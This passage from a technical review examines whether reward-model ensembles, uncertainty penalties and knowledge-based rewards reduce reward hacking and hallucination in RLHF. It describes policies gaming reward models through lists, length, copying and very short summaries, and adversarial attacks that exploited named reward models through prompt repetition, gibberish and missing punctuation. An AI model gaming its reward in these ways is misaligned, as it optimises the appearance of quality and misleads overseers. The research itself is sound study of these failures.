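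In the second test, the team trained the policy with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when the team added a KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and that weight left it with a much lower gold score. Disagreement within the ensemble helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers that some of the reward models overrated.

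This is good evidence that the penalty works as intended. But like other results based on gold scores, it is poor evidence about hallucination, because the experiment can show only the errors that small reward models make when imitating a large one.

### Eisenstein and colleagues: 25 reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) used human-annotated data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a more cautious conclusion. They suspected that earlier ensembles were too uniform because all their members came from the same pretrained model. To test this, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the model's starting values and the sample of text it learned from.

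The team then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these it built two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a "pretrain ensemble", every member has a different pretraining seed. In a "finetune ensemble", the members share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues.

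Two of the tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for the replies of a helpful assistant. The third rewarded summaries of news articles for being consistent with their sources.

The 25 reward models for a task had similar accuracy on held-out data. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged, however, on answers that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models from the same pretrained copy gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and reward models from other copies gave them 2.35. About a tenth of the apparent gain was therefore missing from the first group's scores, and about a quarter from the second's. Reward models that share their pretraining share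 some errors, so their disagreement understates how uncertain the scores are.

The table gives results for best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models. The win rate is how often an even larger T5 reward model scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
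| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Ensembles helped, and pretrain ensembles helped more than finetune ensembles, but the gain came from averaging the rewards. Subtracting the standard deviation, the step that makes the method uncertainty-aware, slightly lowered the win rate in all four comparisons. In reinforcement learning, this uncertainty penalty made little consistent difference. With the weakest KL penalty on Reddit summaries, the pretrain ensemble scored 2.37 with the mean alone and 2.40 with the uncertainty penalty, while the finetune ensemble scored 2.36 and 2.17. A single reward model scored 1.73.

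The cautious rules came out slightly ahead on Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models. This result and the noisy-label results of Coste and colleagues suggest that a penalty is most useful when the individual reward models are poor.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the choice of judge affected how much reward hacking they detected. The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it judged. When the team used PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, they detected more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. A gold model that shares its training data with the reward models may therefore overstate gains.

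### Summaries rewarded for agreeing with their source

The third task comes closest in this literature to testing for hallucination. Its reward models were trained on ANLI, a dataset whose labels show whether a passage supports a statement, rather than on preferences between summaries. They therefore score a summary by whether the article supports it, so a detail in the summary that is missing from the article should lower the score. This measures faithfulness to a source, not accuracy when a model answers from memory.

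Ensembles brought only small improvements here, and the kind of ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward was too easy to satisfy. Every reward model gave high scores to very short summaries, so every policy learned to write them, and averaging the reward models could not remove a weakness they all shared. Early in training, the summaries became much shorter and lost most of their numbers, both with each member of the ensemble and with the ensemble itself.

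A policy can lower its hallucination rate simply by writing less. One article in the dataset reports that a former Premier League footballer and three of his brothers appeared in court over a charity, and gives their ages, home towns and trial date. The summary "Four men have appeared in court" would agree with the article perfectly but leave out nearly everything a reader wants to know. The study's measure cannot distinguish such omissions from real improvement, because the score came from a larger model trained on the same kind of labels, and the team did not report a human count of unsupported details.

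Ensembles also did not stop models from developing habits in the other two tasks. In the preference data, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post.

The copying probably makes a summary more faithful, because a model that repeats the source word for word has little opportunity to invent anything. A better defence against reward hacking might reduce the copying and leave more room for invented details, so hallucination could rise even as reward hacking falls.

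The reward models did not diverge on answers with these habits, although the usual case for ensembles assumes that they diverge on answers unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but can underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into those distant regions.

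### A falsehood on which every reward model agrees

The same weakness applies to false statements, such as a guess at the county judge's birthday. Suppose response C is a fluent sentence with an invented date, and five reward models score it 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0. Response A is an honest "I don't know", which they score close to 2. Response D is truthful but unusual. It explains that the county's birth records are incomplete and says where to look, and the models' scores for it vary.

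| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, abstention | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
| C, fluent falsehood | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.005 | 4.00 |
| D, unusual but truthful | 5.2, 4.7, 4.2, 3.7, 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.625 | 3.89 |

The falsehood (C) has the same variance as the abstention (A), so its reward is still two points higher after the penalty. If the reference policy makes the two equally likely and beta is 1, the best policy makes the falsehood 7.4 times as likely as the abstention.

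The result is worse in the comparison with D. The truthful answer has the highest reward without a penalty, but the falsehood overtakes it when the penalty weight exceeds about 0.32. Although the scores are invented, the Superman example from Banerjee and colleagues showed that the pattern in D is realistic.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* puts the problem in general terms. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u$ of its own, and that these parts are independent. For $K$ models, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

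$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If both parts have a variance of 1, the error variance is 2 for one model, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. More models never bring it below 1. The shared part is also missing from the formula for disagreement, so an ensemble can agree closely and be badly wrong.

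The paper proves that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. If an answer's true quality were three points lower and every reward model's error were three points higher, the scores would be the same. Response C may deserve its 4, or it may deserve a 1 and have a shared error of 3. Deciding between the two requires further assumptions or information from outside the ensemble, such as a fact check.

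The best available evidence on how often reward models agree on a falsehood is indirect, because it comes from language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in data from one public leaderboard and 42% in data from another. These rates were about twice the baselines or more. More accurate models made more similar errors.

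*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These percentages do not apply directly to reward models, because reward models judge answers instead of producing them. But five reward models built from the same pretrained model should share more factual errors than 15 separate language models do. They can also share biases, such as the one against hedging that Fein and colleagues found.

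### Does disagreement track quality?

Penalising disagreement between reward models assumes that the answers they disagree on more are worse. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues tested this assumption at NVIDIA, using two reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score.

On ordinary answers from the starting model, the correlation between the two models' uncertainty and the gold score was −0.05. Uncertainty explained only about 0.25% of the variation in quality, so penalising it would mostly have added noise. On answers from a policy trained to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70, and uncertainty explained about half of the variation. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty is a useful sign of a bad answer, but that differences in uncertainty mean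 little when uncertainty is low.

The second figure, −0.70, is hard to interpret, partly because the policy learned to write answers that one reward model scored highly and the other scored very low. The sample was therefore full of answers that at least one model had rated as bad. The paper also uses the same symbol for the plain gap between the two scores and for a weighted difference dominated by the second model's score, and does not make clear which one the correlations refer to. If it is the weighted difference, the −0.70 partly shows that the second model gave bad answers low scores, which is less surprising than a link between quality and disagreement.

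Bukharin and colleagues therefore do not penalise uncertainty during policy training. Their method, Adv-RM, uses it beforehand to find bad answers and add them to the reward model's training data. An adversarial policy learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$r_1(x,y) - w\,r_2(x,y)$$

where $r_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $r_2$ the score from a second reward model, and $w$ a weight of 8 to 12. The answer must also score higher on $r_1$ than the starting model's average answer to that prompt. The team keeps only the answers with unusually high uncertainty. It pairs each with an above-average answer from the starting model, labels the ordinary answer as preferred, adds about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

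The attacks exposed weaknesses in well-known reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that simply repeated the prompt (human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 100% of cases), Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long answers with gibberish in the middle (83%), and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to answers without punctuation (79%).

Retraining on such examples made RLHF more stable. On real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In the simulated setting, the method did at least as well as subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation, though its best gold score was only a little higher than with standard training. The method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

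This method would also miss Response C. Scores in Adv-RM average 0. With $w$ at 10, gibberish that scores 1 on the first model and −3 on the second gives the adversary a reward of 31. A convincing falsehood that scores 2 on both gives it −18, so the search moves away from such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly. They measured success with gold scores and preference judgements and did not count factual errors. They also describe only weaknesses that a reader can spot without looking anything up.

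### Recent work and the missing experiment

More recent studies have mostly kept the same measures. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (October 2026) compared a new kind of reward model with four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. They train several "expert" sub-networks and merge them into one, so the result takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. They report how accurately each reward model predicted preferences, the scores from a larger reward model, and win rates judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

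A policy trained with the best version of their model won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble's policy, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. Against the variance penalty it won 23.9% and lost 13.7%, and against the minimum it won 28.3% and lost 11.5%. The mean ensemble was therefore the hardest of the three to beat, consistent with the win rates in *Helping or Herding?*. This evidence is indirect because the ensembles' policies were not compared with each other, and the comparisons did not measure factual accuracy.

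Neither the paper by Hahami and colleagues nor the one by Pan and colleagues reports training a policy. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that penalises reward uncertainty and then measures factual errors. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not cover the wider web or news reports and did not systematically cover research on models that handle images.

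A fairly simple experiment could test this. A team would train one policy on an ensemble's mean score and another on the same score with an uncertainty penalty, then compare how many factual questions each policy answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer. For long answers, the team would also need to count the claims, because of the problem with short summaries. Before any training, it could check whether the reward models disagree more about false answers than about true answers to the same question.

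*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to a problem similar to that of response C. Volunteers judged whether statements about pictures were correct, with five people per item and a limit of 20 seconds. People readily notice that a cloudy sky is not "clear and cloudless", but they often miss a false claim that a boat is wooden. The team then trained three models by reinforcement learning against known answers, with an extra penalty for mistakes on items that people had misjudged. The extra penalty had a weight of 0.6 if two of the five volunteers were right about an item, and zero if all five were right.

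Accuracy on the hard-to-verify questions was 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points higher than with the same training without these penalties, while accuracy on the easy ones was 0.3 to 1.4 points higher. The training therefore reduced the errors that ordinary raters would be most likely to overlook, but it needed an answer key to identify them. The weights came from human mistakes, not from disagreement between reward models.

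Rewarding factual accuracy directly has also produced large gains. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward based on VeriScore, which automatically checks the claims in a long answer. Training with this reward cut the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points on six tests of long answers. The reward also included terms for detail and relevance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that these terms keep the policy from settling on overly short answers. The answers became more than 20% more detailed, whereas training for agreement with the source had removed most of the numbers from the news summaries.

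## Does caution about unfamiliar facts reduce hallucination?

Some methods base the reward on what the policy knows rather than on how closely several reward models agree. In small experiments, they have cut false statements substantially, though often by making the policy say less or decline more questions. The first studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that are far less capable than current ones. Later teams have tried the same idea on newer models with up to 32 billion parameters.

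These methods fall between training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards. They usually label data in advance with a fact checker or an answer key, then use the labels to train a reward model or build preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the learned reward.

### The blind guess

Fine-tuning data contain some facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, set out what a model learns from such examples. On a familiar question, the pretrained network already links the question to its answer, and fine-tuning strengthens the link. On an unfamiliar one there is no link to strengthen, but the model can still lower its training loss by learning whichever response does best on average across all the unfamiliar examples:

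$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. The response $P_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the same for every question, so Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess". They predicted that a tuned model would give this response whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

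They tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice experiment, the target answers for unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C, whatever the right answer was. In another experiment, the team labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. This pattern disappeared when the team applied the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity.

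The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. The team used PPO and scored responses against an answer key, giving +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, so guessing was better than abstaining in the first version and worse in the second. As questions became less familiar, the first policy increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained, as the theory predicts. Both policies had already learned by imitation to abstain on 40% of trivia questions and 50% of multiple-choice ones, so there were abstentions to reward from the start of reinforcement learning.

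### Conservative reward models

Reward models also guess blindly when an answer is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At test time, the models scored unfamiliar answers near 1 if all the unfamiliar examples in training had been correct, and near 0 if they had all been wrong.

Ensembles offer little protection here because reward models trained on the same data would share the high default. Lowering the default requires changing the training data.

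Kang and colleagues did this by training the reward model on answers written by Llama 2, the pretrained model it was built from. Most of the details Llama 2 writes about an unfamiliar film are wrong, so the reward model's unfamiliar training examples mostly carry low rewards. The team called the result a conservative reward model. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. Those answers include many correct details that are unfamiliar to Llama 2, so the standard reward model learns to give high rewards to details it cannot check.

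The policies wrote short biographies and plot summaries. FActScore labelled 10,000 answers for each reward model, with +2 for every true fact and −3 for every false one. The table gives the average share of facts that were true in the trained policies' answers.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| RL with the standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
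| RL with the conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two reinforcement-learning policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative policy's advantage came from stating fewer false ones. In plot descriptions, it made roughly 2.5 false statements for every ten true ones, compared with 8.5 for the other policy. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog named Sam who lives with a boy. The conservative policy called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong only about the short films.

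This is some of the most direct evidence that a cautious learned reward reduces false statements, but the method never computes an uncertainty estimate. A low score may also mean either that a claim looks false or that it is merely unfamiliar, and the score doesn't show the policy or a user which is the case.

The two reward models also differed in more than their caution. The conservative one was trained on Llama 2's answers, and the policy was a fine-tuned Llama 2, so its training text closely resembled the text it later scored. That similarity alone may explain why it did better. Kang and colleagues found that the standard model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar topics and the conservative one did not, but either caution or the similarity could explain this result. Training both reward models on the same GPT-3.5 answers, and marking down facts unknown to Llama 2 for only one of them,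 would isolate the effect of caution.

The answers were also very short, because the supervised training used only the first sentence of each Wikipedia article. FActScore supplied the training labels and the final scores, so its mistakes could have affected both.

### Preferences from the model's own confidence

A model's consistency can be used in place of a fact checker. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several biographies of the same person and used GPT-3.5 to split them into single claims and turn each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" They then put each question to the language model 20 times and grouped matching answers. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence for that claim, and marked the biography with the higher average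 confidence as preferred.

The team trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy on the pairs directly, with the loss

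$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The table gives the average number of true and false facts per biography for 7-billion-parameter models. The rows marked "Wikipedia" use FActScore, rather than the model's confidence, to choose the preferred answers.

| Model | True | False | Share true |
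|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, supervised fine-tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama 1, confidence preferences | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia preferences | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Llama 2 Chat, confidence preferences added | 20.9 | 4.8 | 81% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Wikipedia preferences added | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83% |

For Llama 1, training on confidence preferences removed about three quarters of the false facts and a quarter of the true ones. The result for Llama 2 Chat matters more for RLHF, because that model had already been through RLHF and the extra training still reduced its false facts without reducing its true ones. The method failed on medical questions, where false facts per answer rose slightly for both models, from 6.3 to 6.9 for Llama 1 and from 5.5 to 5.7 for Llama 2 Chat.

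The paper's best-known figures, error rates 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than Llama 2 Chat's, come from the version that used Wikipedia. Human fact-checkers examined only that version. In the Llama 2 experiments, the confidence estimates came from Llama 1, so those results do not show a model learning from its own uncertainty.

Another gap in the scoring rule is that it measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether that answer matches the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim gets a confidence of 0.95. The method can steer a policy towards topics on which it answers reliably, but it cannot penalise an error on one of those topics.

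*FLAME* (2024) reports that training for factuality alone, which it likens to the method of Tian and colleagues, made models worse at following instructions. Preference training for instruction-following improved that ability but produced long answers with more factual errors. Combining both kinds of preference improved both factuality and instruction-following over the supervised starting model.

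### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

Two teams independently used the name "reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback" (RLKF) for methods that keep the usual RLHF pipeline but replace human comparisons with automatic ones. These comparisons rank answering above declining when the model can answer correctly, and declining above a wrong answer when it can't.

In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. In most settings, the probe's best accuracy was above 85%. The test left out questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The team then added the probe's output to scores for the consistency of repeated answers and their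 similarity to a known correct answer, and used the total to rank responses for training the reward model.

The effect on the policies was small. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose for four of five models and fell slightly for the fifth, with an average gain of two points. The largest gain was for Qwen-14B, from 43.7% to 49.1%. The study included neither a comparison policy trained with ordinary RLHF on the same questions nor a count of how often the models declined to answer.

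Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *Rejection Improves Reliability*. They started from Llama 2 Chat 7B and sampled several answers to each question. When they had an answer key, they counted a question as known if every sample was right and unknown if none was. Without a key, they made the training pair favour answering if more than half the samples gave the same answer, and declining if fewer did. The RLHF baseline used the same prompts, but its reward model was trained only on general preferences for helpful answers.

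| Test | Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | RLHF | 51.7% | 36.7% | 11.6% |
| TriviaQA | RLKF | 50.1% | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| GSM8K | RLHF | 17.4% | 57.1% | 25.5% |
| GSM8K | RLKF | 17.0% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

On trivia, RLKF halved the number of wrong answers and lost fewer than two correct ones per hundred questions. On GSM8K, where training used agreement instead of an answer key, it removed a smaller share of the errors, and accuracy again barely fell. The loss of correct answers is larger when RLKF is compared with the original chat model with an empty system prompt, which declined almost no questions and got 58.9% of the trivia questions right.

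A test of the reward models suggests why ordinary RLHF did worse. On GSM8K questions that the policy could not solve, the helpfulness reward model scored declining higher than a wrong answer only 27% of the time. Knowledge feedback raised this to 65%. But on questions that the policy could solve, it reduced how often the reward model scored the correct answer higher than declining, from 95% to 71%. The new reward model favored declining more often on both kinds of question, but it also distinguished better between them.

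Xu and colleagues also tried using agreement directly, without training. The model answered each question ten times and declined if its answers did not agree enough. On GSM8K this gave 20.1% correct and 22.9% wrong, better than RLKF on both counts. On arithmetic, RLKF gave fewer wrong answers (11.9% against 20.1%) but also fewer correct ones (31.9% against 37.9%). Training therefore captured only part of the information in the ten samples. The advantage of training is that the model then needs to answer each question only once.

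Knowledge feedback can also go out of date, because the labels describe the model as it was before training. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) addresses this by judging the policy's current answers throughout training. It also attaches rewards to individual words or word pieces, and it reports improvements on two question-answering datasets and on biographies.

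### UAlign

UAlign, introduced by Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, makes the uncertainty explicit. For each training question, the team sampled ten answers, each with a different worked example in the prompt, and computed two numbers:

$$c = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{10}, \qquad e = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log p(s)$$

The first, $c$, is the confidence. The second, $e$, is the semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. To compute it, one groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "the US" and "America", and takes $p(s)$ as the share of answers in group $s$.

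Suppose four of the ten answers are right, so that $c$ is 0.4. If the other six are all different, the entropy is 1.75 and the right answer is still the most common. If the other six are the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0.67 and the wrong answer is the most common. Together, $c$ and the entropy distinguish a fact the model has partly learned from a misconception. Entropy alone cannot, since it is zero whether all ten answers are right or all ten repeat the same mistake.

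Measuring confidence this way requires an answer key, which isn't available when a user asks a new question. The team therefore trained two small add-ons to the language model to predict $c$ and $e$ from the question. The reward model receives both numbers along with the question and the answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. The policy also receives both numbers in its prompt, during and after training. If none of the ten samples was right, the team changed the target answer to "Sorry, I don't know."

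The table gives UAlign's "truthfulness" score for Llama-3-8B. The score counts questions the model knew and answered correctly, plus questions it did not know and declined. A question counts as known if at least one of the sampled answers was right. The first column averages three datasets that the team also used for training, and the second covers one that they did not.

| Method | Same datasets | New dataset |
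|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, no training | 40.32 | 52.98 |
| PPO without the estimates | 41.72 | 48.43 |
| RLKF, following Liang and colleagues | 41.04 | 52.46 |
| UAlign | 43.71 | 55.88 |
| UAlign without confidence | 41.01 | 52.06 |
| UAlign without entropy | 44.25 | 54.43 |

UAlign beat ordinary PPO by two points on the familiar datasets and by more than seven on the new one. Much of the gap on the new dataset arose because PPO training made the model score lower there than the untrained model did with a few worked examples in its prompt. UAlign beat that untrained model by 2.9 points, or about 30 of the 1,025 questions. Mistral-7B scored 52.59 on the new dataset when prompted to recall relevant facts before answering, almost the same as its 52.89 with UAlign.

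Confidence was more useful than entropy. Removing confidence took away most of UAlign's advantage, while removing entropy lowered the score by 1.5 points on the new dataset and slightly improved the average on the others. The reward models show the same pattern. On the new dataset, adding confidence raised the Llama-3 reward model's accuracy from 70.1% to 75.1%, while adding entropy alone raised it to 70.4%. This would be expected if the answer key matters most, because confidence measures how often the model was right and entropy measures only how much its answers varied. Entropy did help Mistral, however, whose score on the new dataset fell from 52.89 to 50.15 without it.

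Tian and colleagues chose preferred biographies and medical answers using two measures that don't use an answer key, entropy and the size of the largest group of answers. They found that neither measure was clearly better.

UAlign's score counts both correct answers and justified refusals, so it does not measure how often the model answers falsely, and little of the gain seems to come from refusals. Xue and colleagues report that, on the new dataset, few-shot prompting correctly answered 77.35% of the known questions and UAlign 79.56%. If the prompted model never declined, its two scores imply that it knew about 68% of all the questions. UAlign's correct answers to those questions would then account for about 54.5 of its 55.88 points, leaving 1.4 points for justified refusals, although about 31% of the questions were unknown. This estimate is rough because the published figures are not entirely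 consistent. It suggests that UAlign mainly helped the model retrieve facts it half knew, and that the model still answered most of the questions it didn't know.

UAlign changes both the reward model and the prompt, so the comparison with PPO cannot show which change helped. The tests also used only short factual questions.

### Tests on newer models

More recent studies have developed new methods instead of repeating these experiments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu developed the method closest to the conservative reward model, described in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers per prompt from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and trained a truthfulness reward model on the supported and refuted claims. They also collected the supported claims into a checklist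 for each prompt. During GRPO training, they rewarded the policy for making claims that the truthfulness reward model classified as true, for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it. They also included the score from an ordinary preference reward model, with a weight of 0.1.

The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model. FActScore is again the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall comes from a different test, LongWiki, and measures how much correct information the answers contain.

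| Training | FActScore | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with ten examples | 46.8% | 0.661 |
| Truthfulness reward only | 69.6% | 0.369 |
| Truthfulness and checklist rewards | 61.2% | 0.681 |
| Model's own estimate that its claims are true | 52.0% | 0.498 |

With the truthfulness reward alone, the policy made far fewer false claims but lost almost half its recall. On LongFact, another long-answer test, a judge preferred its answers to the base model's only 37% of the time. Adding the checklist restored the recall but reversed some of the gain in accuracy, and the judge then preferred the new answers 95% of the time. The combined method also raised FActScore at the other two model sizes, from 36.6% to 55.0% for the smallest and from 40.0% to 59.3% for the largest.

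These results support the main finding of Kang and colleagues for larger models and longer answers, and they show a drawback that was hard to see in short answers. It is still unclear whether caution or familiar training text made the conservative reward model better, because Li and colleagues did not train a truthfulness reward model on another model's claims. The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on the policy's own judgement. Without outside fact checks, the policy lost a quarter of its recall and gained only five points in FActScore.

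A model's internal activations may be a better guide to which claims are doubtful than its stated judgement. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to predict the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked claims by web search. One set of probes flags doubtful claims while the policy writes. The policy then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes reward it for good retractions and corrections. During training, the probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the policy to learn to fool them.

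The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the reduction depended on keeping the probes running while the model answered users. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained policy on its own hallucinated 10% less than the original model while making about as many checkable claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before). Gemini 2.5 Pro also counted the hallucinations in the final test, so any kinds of error it tends to miss would have affected both the training and the evaluation.

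Two other methods from 2026 attach uncertainty to individual claims while the model reasons. *Only Say What You Know* has the model mark how reliable each claim is before it commits to a final answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* first trains the model's stated confidence to match the correctness of each claim, then optimises for factual accuracy. The model can leave out doubtful claims when it answers. The paper reports up to 39.9% better claim accuracy on biographies than competing methods, with no loss of recall. That figure reflects the whole procedure, so it does not show how much the confidence training contributed.

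## Does rewarding "I don't know" reduce false answers?

Rewarding "I don't know" does reduce false answers, at least when training can check answers against known correct ones. Several experiments that rewarded abstentions above wrong answers cut the share of false answers by half or more. Most of the errors removed became abstentions rather than correct answers, and the models usually also withheld some answers they would have got right.

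Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, not human preferences. Ordinary RLHF has no reliable way to identify wrong answers. If the reward model prefers direct wrong answers to hedged ones, as the models Fein and colleagues tested did, training would push the policy toward more false answers.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

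$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and an abstention earns zero. A model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 50% for $\lambda=1$ and 75% for $\lambda=3$. If a model is 60% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is +0.2 points with $\lambda=1$, so it should answer, and −0.6 with $\lambda=3$, so it should abstain. Binary grading corresponds to $\lambda=0$, where any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If an abstention earns $a$ points instead of zero, the threshold becomes $(\lambda+a)/(1+\lambda)$.

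Following this rule means losing correct answers. If the model is 60% likely to be right on each of ten questions, then with $\lambda=3$ it should decline all ten, which avoids about four errors and gives up about six correct answers. This is worthwhile only because the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a correct answer. With $\lambda=1$, extra abstentions are worthwhile only if they remove more errors than correct answers, which is a useful test for the results below.

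The rule describes a model that acts on a known value of $q$, but a policy in training learns only from its sampled answers and their rewards.

### TruthRL: three rewards instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, applied the rule with $\lambda=1$ and trained with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-level reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The advantages are:

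| Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Three levels | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

With two reward levels, the update discourages an abstention as much as a falsehood. If none of the eight responses is correct, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. With three levels, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. In a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.90. The group is thus a small sample for estimating whether $q$ is above 50%.

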